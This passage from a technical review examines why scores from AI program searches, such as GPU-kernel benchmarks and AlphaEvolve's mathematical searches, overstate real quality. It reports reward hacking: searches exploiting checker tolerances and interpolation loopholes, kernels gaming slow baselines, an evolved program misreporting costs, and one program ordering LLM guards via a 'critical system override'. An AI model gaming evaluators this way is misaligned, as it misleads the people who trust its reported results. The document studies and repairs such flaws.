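Even a correct kernel with an accurate timing can look better than it is if the program it competes with is slow. By default, PyTorch runs one operation at a time. It also has a compiler, `torch.compile`, that merges operations automatically. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared several models' kernels with both versions, after rejecting programs that ran no new kernel. The table shows the share of answers on chains of operations that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch:

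| Model | Against default PyTorch | Against compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Dr. Kernel (14 billion parameters) | 25.6% | 1.9% |

These kernels were faster than default PyTorch, but most of the gain was already available to anyone who turned on the compiler.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with one hardware setting. Recent NVIDIA chips have units called Tensor Cores for multiplying matrices. One line of code lets PyTorch use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers, with a slight loss of precision. KernelBench leaves this setting off, so a kernel that merely turns it on and calls NVIDIA's own library appears to be a large improvement.

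When the setting was also turned on for PyTorch, GPT-5.5's average speedup on chains of operations fell from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it only a little further, to 0.85×. Across all problems, the two changes together lowered it from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No other model did better. The slow baseline therefore inflated the speedups more than cheating did, although the hidden tests also mattered on single operations.

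The models may still be able to write fast kernels. When the researchers repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63× on chains of operations. Matrix multiplication takes about half as long in this format, so moving data between operations takes a larger share of the total time and merging operations gives a larger speedup. The models wrote each kernel in a single attempt, without feedback, and a search that uses its earlier results would probably do better.

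Stricter output checks can raise the average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues made the tolerance ten times tighter, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90× to 1.25×, although the kernels had not changed. The share of kernels that passed fell from 99 to 83 percent, and many of the kernels that now failed were slow, so the average over the rest went up. An average speedup is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate.

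### A physical limit on speed

Some false timings are impossible for any program on the given chip, and simple arithmetic is enough to expose them. The ReLU problem uses an input of 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, each of which takes up 4 bytes:

4,096 × 393,216 × 4 bytes ≈ 6.44 GB.

A kernel has to read all of this and write an output of the same size, so it moves about 12.9 GB. The H200 chip used in the test can move at most 4.8 TB per second to and from its memory. The shortest possible time is therefore

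12.9 GB / 4,800 GB per second ≈ 2.7 milliseconds.

If the 374× speedup were real, PyTorch would take at least 374 × 2.7 milliseconds, or about one second, for an operation that should take a few milliseconds. We can tell from this, without looking at the code or running another test, that the kernel cannot have read its input.

Arithmetic can also set the limit, because a chip can do only so many operations per second. Lin and colleagues calculate both times and take the longer one:

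minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / memory bandwidth).

In one of their problems, the chip needs about 0.016 milliseconds to move the data and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so the lower limit on the run time is 0.06 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to run faster than its limit, they inspect both the kernel and the limit calculation.

That inspection is necessary because the calculation uses only the sizes of the inputs, not their values. A program that correctly returns zeros for a problem whose answer is always zero would also beat the limit, but the flaw would be in the problem.

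The hardware limit also fails to catch false speedups when the reported time is still physically possible. Lin and colleagues found kernels that were ten times as fast as PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the limit. An exploit could make such a kernel look five times faster without producing an impossible time. The check therefore works best on simple operations such as ReLU, where good code already runs close to the limit.

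### Tests inside working software

Another approach is to put the kernel into the software that will use it and time the whole system. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 31 tasks built from real code changes to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models. The evaluator replaces the existing kernel with the new one, then tests the new kernel alone, the accuracy of a model that uses it and the speed of the complete system. On average, the LLMs writing the kernels succeeded in 18.7 percent of attempts and preserved the accuracy of the model using the kernel in 47.7 percent, and the complete system ran at about the same speed as before.

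Huang and colleagues argue that tests of complete systems are harder to exploit, because making a complete system faster is a real improvement. This is a good argument where the concern is trivial kernels or slow baselines, since the comparison is with code that people already use. It is weaker where a program can interfere with the test itself. On GSO, a benchmark in which AI agents speed up existing software, frontier models exploited the test setup on realistic tasks too.

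Timing the whole system also makes real gains harder to see. If a kernel accounts for 5 percent of the running time, doubling its speed saves 2.5 percent overall, which can be less than the variation between two runs of the same program.

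## Numerical tolerance and finite checks in mathematical searches

Evaluators in mathematical searches often check an approximation, even though a computer can check many mathematical answers exactly. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so most evaluators accept small errors. Evaluators can also test a condition only at a limited number of points or sizes. A search can exploit both the error tolerance and the untested cases.

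The broadest evidence comes from Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Terence Tao, a coauthor of the study, wrote in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's checking code.

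### Loopholes and repairs

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried compares a function with copies of itself shifted by different amounts, and asks how large the smallest of these overlaps can be. The evaluator used numerical integration, which estimates an area from a function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and they report that it always ended up with a highly irregular one, for which the estimate was so inaccurate that the score was higher than is mathematically possible. In related problems, they allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. A computer can integrate these exactly by adding up rectangles. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved several published bounds.

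Another loophole came from joining points with straight lines. A graph is a set of points, some of them linked in pairs by edges, and the problem is to find how few triangles a graph can have at each density of edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted their triangle density against their edge density, connected the dots and measured the area under the line. A smaller area scored better. But between some of the dots the true minimum curves above the straight line, so the line can pass through values no graph can achieve. For example, a large graph with half of all possible edges can be free of triangles, while one with two thirds of them must have a triangle density of at least 2/9. Halfway between these edge densities, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose graphs that exploited this gap and got a smaller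 area than the correct answer.

The repair uses the facts that removing edges never creates triangles and that raising the edge density by *d* raises the triangle density by at most 3*d*. Each graph therefore gives an upper bound on both sides of its dot, with a flat line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. In the example, the two graphs now give a bound no better than 0.222 at the halfway point, so the search can improve its score there only by finding a better graph. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the true curve.

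The researchers blocked a third loophole in a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that shrinks to zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. They therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube with side length 100.

Their evaluators that contained language models were even easier to exploit. In one logic puzzle, a program had to question three guards, played by a cheap model, to find a $110 prize. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that always wins in theory, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the questions. A later program earned the full $110 without solving the puzzle, by announcing a "critical system override" and ordering the guards to tell the truth.

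### What a small tolerance is worth

The circle-packing problem from earlier sections shows how much a tolerance can add to a score. The score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square. Each circle must stay inside the square, and the distance between any two centres must be at least the sum of the two radii.

Suppose a checker allows an error of up to *t* in each of these conditions. Take a valid packing and add *t*/2 to every radius. Each circle now sticks out of the square by at most *t*/2, and each pair overlaps by at most *t*/2 + *t*/2 = *t*, so the packing still passes. The sum of the radii has risen by

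26 × *t*/2 = 13*t*,

or 0.000013 when *t* is one millionth.

Published records differ by similar amounts. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents another open-source search system, gives AlphaEvolve's original score in full. Georgiev and colleagues cite a later refinement posted to the OpenEvolve project, and Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, gives the best known value:

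| Packing | Sum of radii | Gain over the row above | Tolerance *t* that would add as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's original | 2.635862756 | | |
| Refinement posted to OpenEvolve | 2.635977 | 0.000114 | 0.0000088 |
| Best known | 2.635983085 | 0.0000061 | 0.00000047 |

The last gain is less than half of what a tolerance of one millionth would add to the score without a better packing. Ishibashi and colleagues reported a score of 2.63599, which, if rounded in the usual way, is at least 0.0000019 higher than the best known value. It could be a better packing, but a tolerance of 0.00000015 would also explain it.

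A search can benefit from a tolerance even when its program wasn't written to exploit it. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026), Berthold, Kamp and colleagues solved packing problems with standard optimisation software. Such solvers typically allow errors of about one millionth and tend to use that allowance to improve the result. Evolved programs often call similar software. Berthold and colleagues mention an OpenEvolve study in which the language model settled on a standard solver for its packings.

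How much overlap an error allows also depends on how the condition is written. Many programs compare squared distances to avoid calculating square roots. In this packing, the radii of two average-sized circles add up to about 0.2, so an error of *t* in the squared condition lets them overlap by about 2.5*t*.

Some evaluators accept overlaps but subtract a penalty for them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may ignore such a penalty and suggests making it much larger. This may not be enough if the penalty grows with the square of the overlap. Enlarging every radius by a small amount *e* raises the score in proportion to *e* and the penalty in proportion to *e*², so a small enough overlap always raises the net score. A heavier penalty shrinks the overlap that scores best but does not eliminate it. For their polygon packings, Georgiev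 and colleagues chose a penalty under which no locally best arrangement could contain an overlap.

### Exact checks and safe margins

The most direct remedy is to remove the tolerance. Agarwal wrote the position and radius of each of the 26 circles to 50 decimal places and treated these decimals as exact fractions. A program then used whole-number arithmetic to confirm all 429 conditions, four for each circle and one for each of the 325 pairs. The best known packing is therefore valid, although a better one may exist. Agarwal also proved that no packing can exceed 2.71692, about 3 percent above the best known value.

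Part of that proof uses interval arithmetic. The computer replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it and rounds outward at every step. If the whole final range satisfies an inequality, the inequality is true despite the rounding.

Adding a safety margin takes less work. If a packing passes with tolerance *t*, subtracting *t* from every radius makes it valid and lowers the sum of the 26 radii by 26*t*. Berthold and colleagues did something similar. They cut the solver's tolerance to one hundred-millionth, tightened the conditions by the same amount and then adjusted the circles using high-precision arithmetic. Their record for 32 circles is 2.93957, up from 2.93794. That gain is about 100 times larger than a tolerance of one millionth could produce. They still describe their final check, which uses ordinary computer arithmetic with no tolerance, as less than a proof.

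Georgiev and colleagues used a margin of this kind when they looked for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They divided space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, which gave a volume of at least 1.81. Their best estimate is 1.84, but even the lower bound exceeds the estimated 1.77 of the best earlier design.

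An approximate answer can sometimes be rounded to an exact one, which is then checked instead. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, and Novikov and colleagues gave the result as 593 points with whole-number coordinates that mark the directions of the spheres. If the smallest distance between two points is at least the largest distance from any point to the centre, every pair is at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and the spheres do not overlap. The squares of these distances are whole numbers, so a computer can compare them exactly.

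Rounding works for inequalities that hold with some margin. It usually fails for equations, because any small change makes them false. For example, a spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which certain polynomials have exactly the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted sets with a total error below 10⁻⁸, some of which would improve on published results if confirmed. Confirming a set requires a proof that an exact solution lies close to it. The researchers left this to future work, so the sets are still candidates.

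Exact arithmetic is slower, which matters when the evaluator runs thousands of times. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast but "leaky" check with a slower one that used exact fractions. A search could use the fast check throughout and the exact one only on its best answer. This protects the published result, but the search may still waste its budget on invalid answers, as the cache search did.

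### From tested cases to all cases

Once a computer has checked a packing exactly, the result holds wherever anyone uses it, because the claim concerns only that one packing. A formula or program meant to work for every size *n* has to be correct in infinitely many cases, and the evaluator can test only finitely many of them.

A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every *n* but scored it only when *n* was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of these programs on other sizes, it was optimal for only some of them, which testing more perfect squares would not have revealed.

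Results can mislead even in very large cases. In another problem, the goal is to choose a set of *N* numbers so that the larger of two collections, all their sums and all their products, is as small as possible. The arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, with *N* about √*p*. The best general construction gives a size of about *N*^1.5. For primes near one billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The researchers concluded that this was an effect of small size, because the construction resembled an older one whose exponent has the form 2 − *c*/log log *N*. With *c* = 1.2 for illustration, the exponent is 1.49 at *N* ≈ 31,600, which looks like an improvement. It then rises toward 2, but so slowly that no feasible experiment would show the change, and it is still only 1.78 when *N* is 10^100.

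A proof removes this doubt. The finite-field result mentioned earlier concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, the space has *p*³ points, with arithmetic modulo a prime *p*. AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, with

(2*p*³ + 7*p*² − 1)/8

points. For *p* = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points, and a direct count agrees. Deep Think, the AI system that wrote the proof, also derived formulas like this one, and the researchers compared them with actual counts for several primes. That comparison gave them some confidence, but only the computer-checked proof made them certain. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the counts and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, the system that writes computer-checkable proofs, so the researchers checked it by hand.

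Another problem compares a polynomial's roots with its critical points, where its slope is zero. The goal is to find the smallest constant α such that, for every polynomial of a given degree whose roots add up to zero, the sum of the fourth powers of the critical points' absolute values is at most α times the same sum for the roots. For degree 5, the researchers expected 0.6, but AlphaEvolve's results pointed to about 0.543. The polynomial (*z* − 2)³(*z* + 3)² shows that no smaller constant can work, because the sum is 114 for its critical points and 210 for its roots, and 114/210 ≈ 0.543. The claim that this constant works for every such polynomial of degree 5 remained a conjecture until Tang, a mathematician outside the project, proved it after the study appeared.

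*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three other problems, likewise treats the system's constructions as conjectures or proof sketches and leaves the general argument to mathematicians.

### How much the results matter

A correct result may still be unimportant. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the value of the first published results, though he stressed that he is not a mathematician. The new kissing number closes only 0.36 percent of the gap between the old record of 592 and the proven upper bound of 868. Davis suspected that the theoretical work behind the old record would lead to more new mathematics than AlphaEvolve's extra sphere.

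He also examined a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For matrices of real numbers, the method therefore needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 steps involve complex numbers. The count of 48 is correct, but it may be the wrong measure for someone who wants a faster program.

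Davis also complained about missing evidence. The first announcement described 13 improvements from more than 50 problems, but did not name the problems that AlphaEvolve had failed to improve or report how much work the successes took. The 67-problem study largely fills the first gap by reporting failures as well as successes. It partly fills the second by giving running times and costs for some problems.

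Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team got comparable results in a day or two, often outside their own fields. Tao, quoted by Google DeepMind (2026), values the system for quickly testing whether a proposed inequality has counterexamples, which helps mathematicians decide what to try to prove.

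## Why the best score overstates quality when evaluation is noisy

A circle packing gets the same score every time a computer checks it, but running times vary between runs. So do the results of any program that calls a language model, because the model may answer the same question differently. If a search keeps the best of many noisy scores, that score will be too high on average, even when the evaluator has no fault to exploit. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In the terms used earlier, selection makes the noise, *S* − *M*, positive on average for the winner.

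### The largest of many noisy scores

Suppose a search tests 100 equally good candidates on 100 questions each, and every candidate has a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. For any one candidate, the error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But the largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best candidate scores about

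50 + 2.5 × 5 = 62.5 percent.

The best candidate's score overstates its quality by 12.5 points, and it would score about 50 percent on a second test. The overstatement would be 7.7 points with 10 candidates and 16.2 points with 1,000. Using four times as many questions would halve the overstatement in each case.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the choice may still be sound. In this example, all the candidates are equally good, so choosing the top scorer does no harm, and only the estimate of its quality is wrong.

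*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect doesn't require normal errors or equally good candidates. Let A be the candidate with the highest score and B the one that is truly best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true quality is at most B's, so A's score minus its true quality is at least as large as B's. If the scores are unbiased, this difference averages zero for B, so it must average zero or more for A.

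The overstatement shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart, because luck then decides the winner less often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values. The overstatement is 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal, 0.54 when neighbours are one standard error apart (corrected from 0.22 in the original paper), and 0.07 when they are three standard errors apart. Late in a search, when many candidates are small variations on the same program, the differences are likely to be small and the overstatement close to its maximum.

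### Shrinking a score toward the average

A simple formula can correct the winner's score. Suppose the candidates' true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the noise is normal with standard deviation *e*. The best estimate of the quality of a candidate with score *S* is

*m* + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (*S* − *m*).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. For example, if the average quality is 50 percent, *s* is 3 points and *e* is 5 points, the fraction is 9/34, or about 0.265. A candidate that scores 65 percent then has an estimated quality of

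50 + 0.265 × 15 ≈ 54 percent.

If all the candidates are equally good, *s* is zero and the estimate is always 50.

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when every score is equally noisy, but it can reverse the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. With the same *m* and *s*, a score of 66 on 100 questions shrinks to 54.2, while a score of 62 on 400 questions shrinks only to 57.1.

The corrected estimates are unbiased only if the assumed distribution is right. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that assuming too wide a spread of true qualities leaves part of the bias in place. Program search rarely produces a normal distribution, because some edits break the program completely. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that when language models rewrote their own instructions, occasional rewrites were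 similarly disastrous, and in such cases the normal formula corrected high scores too little.

The formula also helps to decide whether to test more candidates or to test each one more often. Suppose a search can afford 100 tests of 100 questions each, with the same *m*, *s* and *e* as before. The gains below are in points above the average candidate:

| Candidates | Tests of each | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's real gain |
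|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Testing every candidate only once gives the highest reported score but a winner with the lowest true quality. The calculation treats candidates as independent, but in a real search later programs build on earlier ones, so the best balance between testing more candidates and repeating tests will vary.

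### Lucky scores inside the search

A program search selects many times, and luck at one step affects the next. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points and the comparison with its parent has a standard error of 5 points. The edit will look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, it will appear to gain 2.6 points on average. Harmful edits were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. After the first rewrite of a simple instruction, only 4 to 39 percent of further rewrites improved on the current version.

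A lucky score also makes later progress harder to see. If a parent's score is 8 points too high, a new program that is 2 points better will appear 6 points worse. Errors of this size occur. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) describes searches for designs of agents that act in physical or simulated spaces. One selected design succeeded in 43, 32 and 41 percent of attempts when the researchers ran it three times on the same set of tasks.

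In Hu and Tang's main experiment, each loop generated four rewrites of the current instruction at a time and kept the best one if it scored higher. With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The loops reused their selection questions, so much of the gap reflects which questions happened to be in the set. The next section covers this problem.

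The researchers also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none beat the simple rule over whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions at the end was more useful. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, though that error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

### Simple baselines and noisy scaffold tests

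Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether elaborate search systems do better than very simple ones. Their first baseline, independent sampling, gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs and then shows the model a few that ran successfully, chosen at random, when it writes the next batch. Neither uses scores to choose parents. In three of the four domains they tested, the comparison came out as follows:

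| Domain | Budget per problem | Rival system | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation heuristics | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The result on each mathematical problem comes from a single ShinkaEvolve run, so luck may have affected some of these results. The prompt also mattered, since ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

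The fourth domain was the design of agent scaffolds, the prompts and control code around a language model. Each scaffold had to answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions per exam. The searches scored scaffolds by running each one three times on the 2024 exam, which gave only 90 answers per scaffold. Independent sampling evaluated 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and ADAS, an earlier scaffold search, up to 90. The researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 exam.

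All three searches chose scaffolds that did worse on the 2025 exam than a plain majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two exams, compared with about 5 for the majority votes. The 2025 exam was probably harder, which would explain a drop for every method but not the larger drop for the chosen scaffolds.

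Luck could account for much of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs of each question. With three runs, that implies a standard error of about

0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points,

so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it is. This is only a rough figure, because the estimate comes from a majority vote on the 2025 exam. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, their accuracy on the 2024 exam was indeed lower than first reported, and ShinkaEvolve's choice was no better than that of independent sampling.

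They recommend an evaluation cascade, in which the search gives every scaffold a short test and then retests the most promising ones, for example the top 20 percent, with more repetitions. This costs about half as much as giving every scaffold the longer test. For final results, they recommend reporting a 95 percent confidence interval based on at least 300 answers, such as ten runs of a 30-question exam.

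A cascade reduces the overstatement but does not eliminate it. If the second stage runs each question ten times and the search uses only those new scores to pick the best of ten equally good scaffolds, the winner's score will still overstate its quality by about 1.9 points. A third test of the winner alone would remove that bias.

Gideoni and colleagues also choose scaffolds by the "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every rival. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20 percent, while another scores 12 percent nine times out of ten and 100 percent the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8 percent, but the first wins 90 percent of comparisons. This measure suits a user who needs a good result from a single run, though someone who runs the scaffold many times may reasonably prefer the higher average.

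With the cascade and this measure, independent sampling found a better scaffold than any of the original searches had. That scaffold performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

### One seed or forty

Chance also affects which programs a search finds, even when the evaluator has no noise. Oved and colleagues measured this by running EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve with 40 seeds of 200 iterations on each of five tasks. The tasks were transaction scheduling, circle packing, PRISM (scheduling the serving of language models), Cloudcast (planning cheap ways to send data to many destinations) and the Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible).

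Two tasks had a different leader at one seed and at forty. The table gives the expected best score, in thousandths for Cloudcast and hundredths for Heilbronn:

| Search system | Cloudcast, 1 seed | Cloudcast, 40 seeds | Heilbronn, 1 seed | Heilbronn, 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 (3rd) | 1.82 (1st) | 2.955 (2nd) | 3.523 (1st) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (2nd) | 1.52 (3rd) | 2.931 (3rd) | 3.388 (3rd) |
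| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (1st) | 1.59 (2nd) | 3.039 (1st) | 3.498 (2nd) |

Extra seeds raise the best score more for a system whose results vary more between seeds, so its best score can be higher than that of a system that does better on average. On Heilbronn, EvoX's best result is a real arrangement of points with a correct score of 3.52, but someone who runs EvoX once should expect about 2.96.

The reversal on Cloudcast is larger, but it may not be real. In a follow-up study with the same settings, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that EvoX's top Cloudcast program had misreported its transfer costs. The Heilbronn evaluator checks program output properly, and no faulty programs turned up there. But EvoX's lead on Heilbronn at forty seeds is only 0.7 percent, and another forty seeds might reverse it.

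On PRISM, the three systems almost tie with one seed, but AdaEvolve leads by 2 percent with forty seeds. EvoX leads by a tiny margin on circle packing at both budgets. OpenEvolve and EvoX swap second and third place on transaction scheduling, but invalid schedules distort that ranking.

The best way to divide a budget between seeds and iterations also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each.

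Search luck does not always matter this much. *RRSI* (2026), which presents a search for agent scaffolds, compares two complete runs from the same starting point. Their results differed by 1.8 points on one benchmark and by at most 0.6 on the others, which is less than the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. Two runs give limited evidence, though.

### Comparing methods by tokens

Studies often compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving both the same number of candidates. Oved, Pony and colleagues argue that this is unfair because evolutionary prompts include earlier programs and so use more tokens. An evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and task, while an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

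With token budgets matched and invalid programs removed, evolution and sampling differed by 5 percent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead on one of those 12. Evolution won by 23 to 28 percent on the other three, which were all on Heilbronn.

With invalid programs removed, evolution's average advantage was 8.5 percent for equal numbers of candidates and still 6.9 percent for equal tokens. The check for invalid programs made the largest correction, cutting AdaEvolve's advantage on transaction scheduling from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

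Small percentage differences can also matter. On circle packing, a 4 percent advantage adds about 0.1 to the sum of the radii, roughly a thousand times the gap between AlphaEvolve's original packing and the best known one. The comparison also stops when the pool of 8,000 samples runs out, while evolution is still improving and sampling has nearly levelled off.

The result also depends on the language model. The main experiments used GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, evolution did better by 53 to 59 percent on Cloudcast and by an average of 30 percent across the three systems tasks.

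### What repeated measurement leaves in place

Averaging *r* independent tests of a candidate divides the random error in its score by √*r*. Four tests halve the error, and a hundred reduce it to a tenth. This works only if the tests are independent. If another job slows the chip throughout a session, all ten timings from that session will be too long, and averaging them won't remove the error.

Retesting only the final winner corrects its reported score but cannot recover better programs that the search discarded after an unlucky test. A cascade has an advantage over a single final check because it gives those programs a second test before the search drops them.

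Rerunning an evaluation does not remove scoring error, so the incomplete schedules described earlier kept their inflated scores when rerun. It also does not make up for a small set of instances. Ten runs of an AIME exam give 300 answers but still cover only 30 questions. More questions would help, but they would not remove every source of error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an analysis of 22 agent benchmarks, found that the choice of scaffold can change how models rank and that adding tasks does not always make a ranking reliable.

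A precise score may also measure the wrong thing. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares methods that choose candidates for training image classifiers by their scores after one pass through the data. It then measures the chosen candidates again after 20 passes. The early and final scores agreed well on one set of images, but their correlation was almost zero on another. On that second set, a brute-force search through thousands of candidates had the highest average early score and the lowest average final score. Repeating the one-pass test would have made the early scores more precise but no better at predicting the final ones.

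## Overfitting to the training instances

A score can be free of noise and correctly computed but still too high because the program is overfitted to the evaluator's instances (*C* − *K* in the earlier notation). An overfitted program's answers are complete and valid, and it may get the same score on every rerun.

### How a program comes to fit its instances

Suppose an evaluator uses five lists of items, as EoH's did, and an edit changes a constant in the packing rule without making the rule better or worse in general. On each list, the edited rule uses one bin fewer or one bin more, with equal probability. Half of all such edits save bins over the five lists together, and those save an average of 0.375 bins per list. The search would need to try only about 40 edits to find 20 that save bins. If it keeps those 20 and their effects add up, the rule will on average use 7.5 fewer bins per list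 in the evaluator but no fewer on new lists. For a rule that started with 2,020 bins against a lower bound of 2,000, the excess would seem to have fallen by more than a third.

Besides constants, a program can fit its instances through special cases, such as a rule never to leave exactly 13 units of space in a bin, and through thresholds at which it switches methods. These features are not always signs of overfitting. One program in EvoTrace, a dataset of runs recorded by Pelleriti and colleagues, must encode numbers as graphs. It uses graphs with four, five or six points only if it needs at most 11, 34 or 156 different ones, respectively. Those are the numbers of structurally different graphs of each size, so the thresholds follow from the problem and will work on any instance. Another program in the dataset slows its random search at a rate of 0.99993 per step, where an earlier version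 used 0.99992, and nothing comparable explains the change.

The number of constants tends to grow during a search. In the mathematical runs in EvoTrace, the median winning program contained 1.7 times as many numbers as its starting program. The count grew very little in the contest programs, which started out long. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) describes an NVIDIA program search for radio receivers and also reports that tunable constants typically multiply as the algorithms become more complex. Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues warn in the paper that such a search can overfit to its evaluator, including the simulated radio channels and the chip used to measure speed.

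Researchers in automatic program repair met this problem before language models wrote the programs. Their systems changed a faulty program at random, or according to fixed patterns, until it passed a set of tests. Passing the tests was weak evidence of a repair. In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined the published patches of three systems and found that the great majority were wrong. Most amounted to deleting a feature, which removes the failure along with behaviour that no test covered. Some patches did not even pass the tests, because of mistakes in the scripts that ran them. Researchers came to call patches that pass the tests "plausible" and only those that fix the fault "correct".

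### What a bound can guarantee

Probability theory limits how far a score can stray from a program's true average, provided that someone chooses the programs before seeing the instances. Suppose there are *k* such programs and *n* independent instances of the same kind, each scored from 0 to 1. For a single program, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of an error larger than *t* is at most 2 exp(−2*nt*²). The chance that at least one of *k* programs has such an error is at most *k* times as large. Setting 2*k* exp(−2*nt*²) equal to *d* and solving for *t* shows that, with probability at least 1 − *d*, every program's error is at most

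√(ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*)).

With *d* = 0.05, the bound takes these values:

| Programs | 5 instances | 2,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 0.051 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.32 | 0.066 |

An error of 1.32 is larger than the whole scale, so the bound is uninformative with five instances and a million programs. With 2,000 instances, testing a million programs instead of one only about doubles the possible error, because the bound depends on the logarithm of *k*. Adding instances shrinks the bound faster than testing fewer programs does, but confirming small differences still takes many instances. An evaluator would need about 87,500 to bring the bound down to 0.01 for a million programs. For bin packing, *n* is the number of lists, not the number of items in them.

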